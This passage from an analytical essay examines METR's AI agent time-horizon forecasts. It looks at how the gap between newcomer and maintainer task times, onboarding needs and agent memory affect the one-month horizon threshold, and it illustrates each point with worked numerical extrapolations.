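On short jobs, the fixed cost accounts for most of the gap. As jobs get longer, its share shrinks and the gap approaches 2.1:

| Maintainer's time | Newcomer's time | Context gap | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 14 months |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 9 months |
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 3.3 | 6 months |
| 8 hours | 18 hours | 2.3 | 4 months |
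| 40 hours | 87 hours | 2.2 | 4 months |

If this pattern holds, using a gap of 12 for a full day's work would more than triple the delay. The fall from about 8 to 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified also suggests this pattern, although those ratios rely on estimated times.

The line is only an illustration, because it comes from very few points and its slope depends entirely on Issue 8, which the baseliner never properly finished. If the baseliner could have finished it in another half hour, the slope would be 4.1 instead of 2.1, and the gap on an eight-hour job would be 4.3. The eight-hour row also extrapolates to jobs 24 times as long as the longest one METR timed with both groups.

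A shrinking gap would also mean that METR's chart understates how fast agents are catching up with maintainers. Suppose a horizon rises from two to 12 hours of newcomer time, a sixfold increase. On the line, these figures correspond to 23 minutes and 5.1 hours of maintainer time, a 13-fold increase. A newcomer would spend most of the first two hours getting oriented and nearly all of the next ten on the work itself. On much longer tasks, both measures grow at almost the same rate.

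The gap between newcomer and maintainer times could also widen with task length if long jobs rely more on knowledge of other teams, earlier decisions and priorities. METR's chart would then overstate progress. Suppose newcomers took twice as long as maintainers on one-hour jobs and 12 times as long on 40-hour jobs. For the horizon in maintainer time to rise from one hour to 40, the measured horizon would have to rise from two hours to 480, which is 7.9 doublings instead of 5.3. A doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's chart would then correspond to about 5.4 months for maintainers' work.

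METR could distinguish these cases by timing newcomers and maintainers on jobs that take the maintainers four hours or more. Even a handful of these jobs would provide more evidence about long tasks than additional five-minute issues would.

### Learning the context on the job

Seventy minutes of orientation is far less than new employees need. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often take weeks to start contributing economic value, and they cite a human-resources magazine article that puts onboarding at a few weeks to more than a year.

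One reason for the difference is that a single issue requires only a small part of what an employee eventually learns. METR's contractors didn't have to get to know colleagues or learn several systems to fix a bug in its analysis code. Junior employees are also still learning general skills, as well as context. The fixed time needed to learn the context for a substantial job in a large company is probably between an hour and several weeks.

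The gap stays large on much longer jobs if newcomers need more time to learn the system. If a newcomer needs four weeks, or 160 hours, to learn it and then works as fast as an insider, a job that takes the insider eight hours takes the newcomer 21 times as long. The newcomer takes 5 times as long on a 40-hour job and twice as long on a 160-hour job. If learning the system takes a full year, or about 2,000 hours, the newcomer still takes about 13 times as long on a one-month job.

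Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a one-month horizon as the threshold for their forecast. The first is that new employees begin to complete their onboarding and produce value at around one month, so an AI with a one-month horizon could be capable of acquiring context as they do, and therefore of also doing high-context work. The second comes from a 2023 post by Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task could write large applications, found startups and make scientific discoveries.

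The onboarding argument implies that the context gap matters less as horizons get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't be expected to do a job that first requires two weeks of learning, even if an insider could do it quickly. A one-month horizon covers those two weeks of learning and another two weeks of work.

An agent could reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks without having shown that it can learn a job. Debugging one self-contained system for a month tests persistence and planning more than the ability to find out what an organization wants. Earlier models tended not to look for information they needed. Newer models may have overcome this, but a benchmark that supplies all the context is a poor test of whether they have.

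A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a replacement. A company would not be satisfied if half of its new employees could not do their jobs after a month.

In other respects, one month may be longer than necessary. Albanie's point about reading speed suggests that an agent could absorb a company's written context far faster than a person, so it might handle high-context work well before its horizon reached a month. How much this helps depends on how much of its context the company has written down. Albanie would like to see a study comparing people's onboarding time with their time on the task. Running agents on the same tasks, with and without the material new employees receive, would test his prediction directly.

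It also matters whether the agent keeps what it has learned. An employee goes through onboarding once and benefits on every later job. Under the fixed-cost line, a newcomer who remembers everything would need about 4.7 hours for 20 five-minute issues in the same repository, 2.8 times as long as the maintainer. A newcomer who started afresh each time would need 27 hours. Every issue therefore counts as an 81-minute task for an agent that starts afresh, while the later issues count as 11-minute tasks for one that remembers. With a two-hour horizon and the usual slope, METR's formula predicts success on 58% of the 81-minute tasks and 89% of the 11-minute ones.
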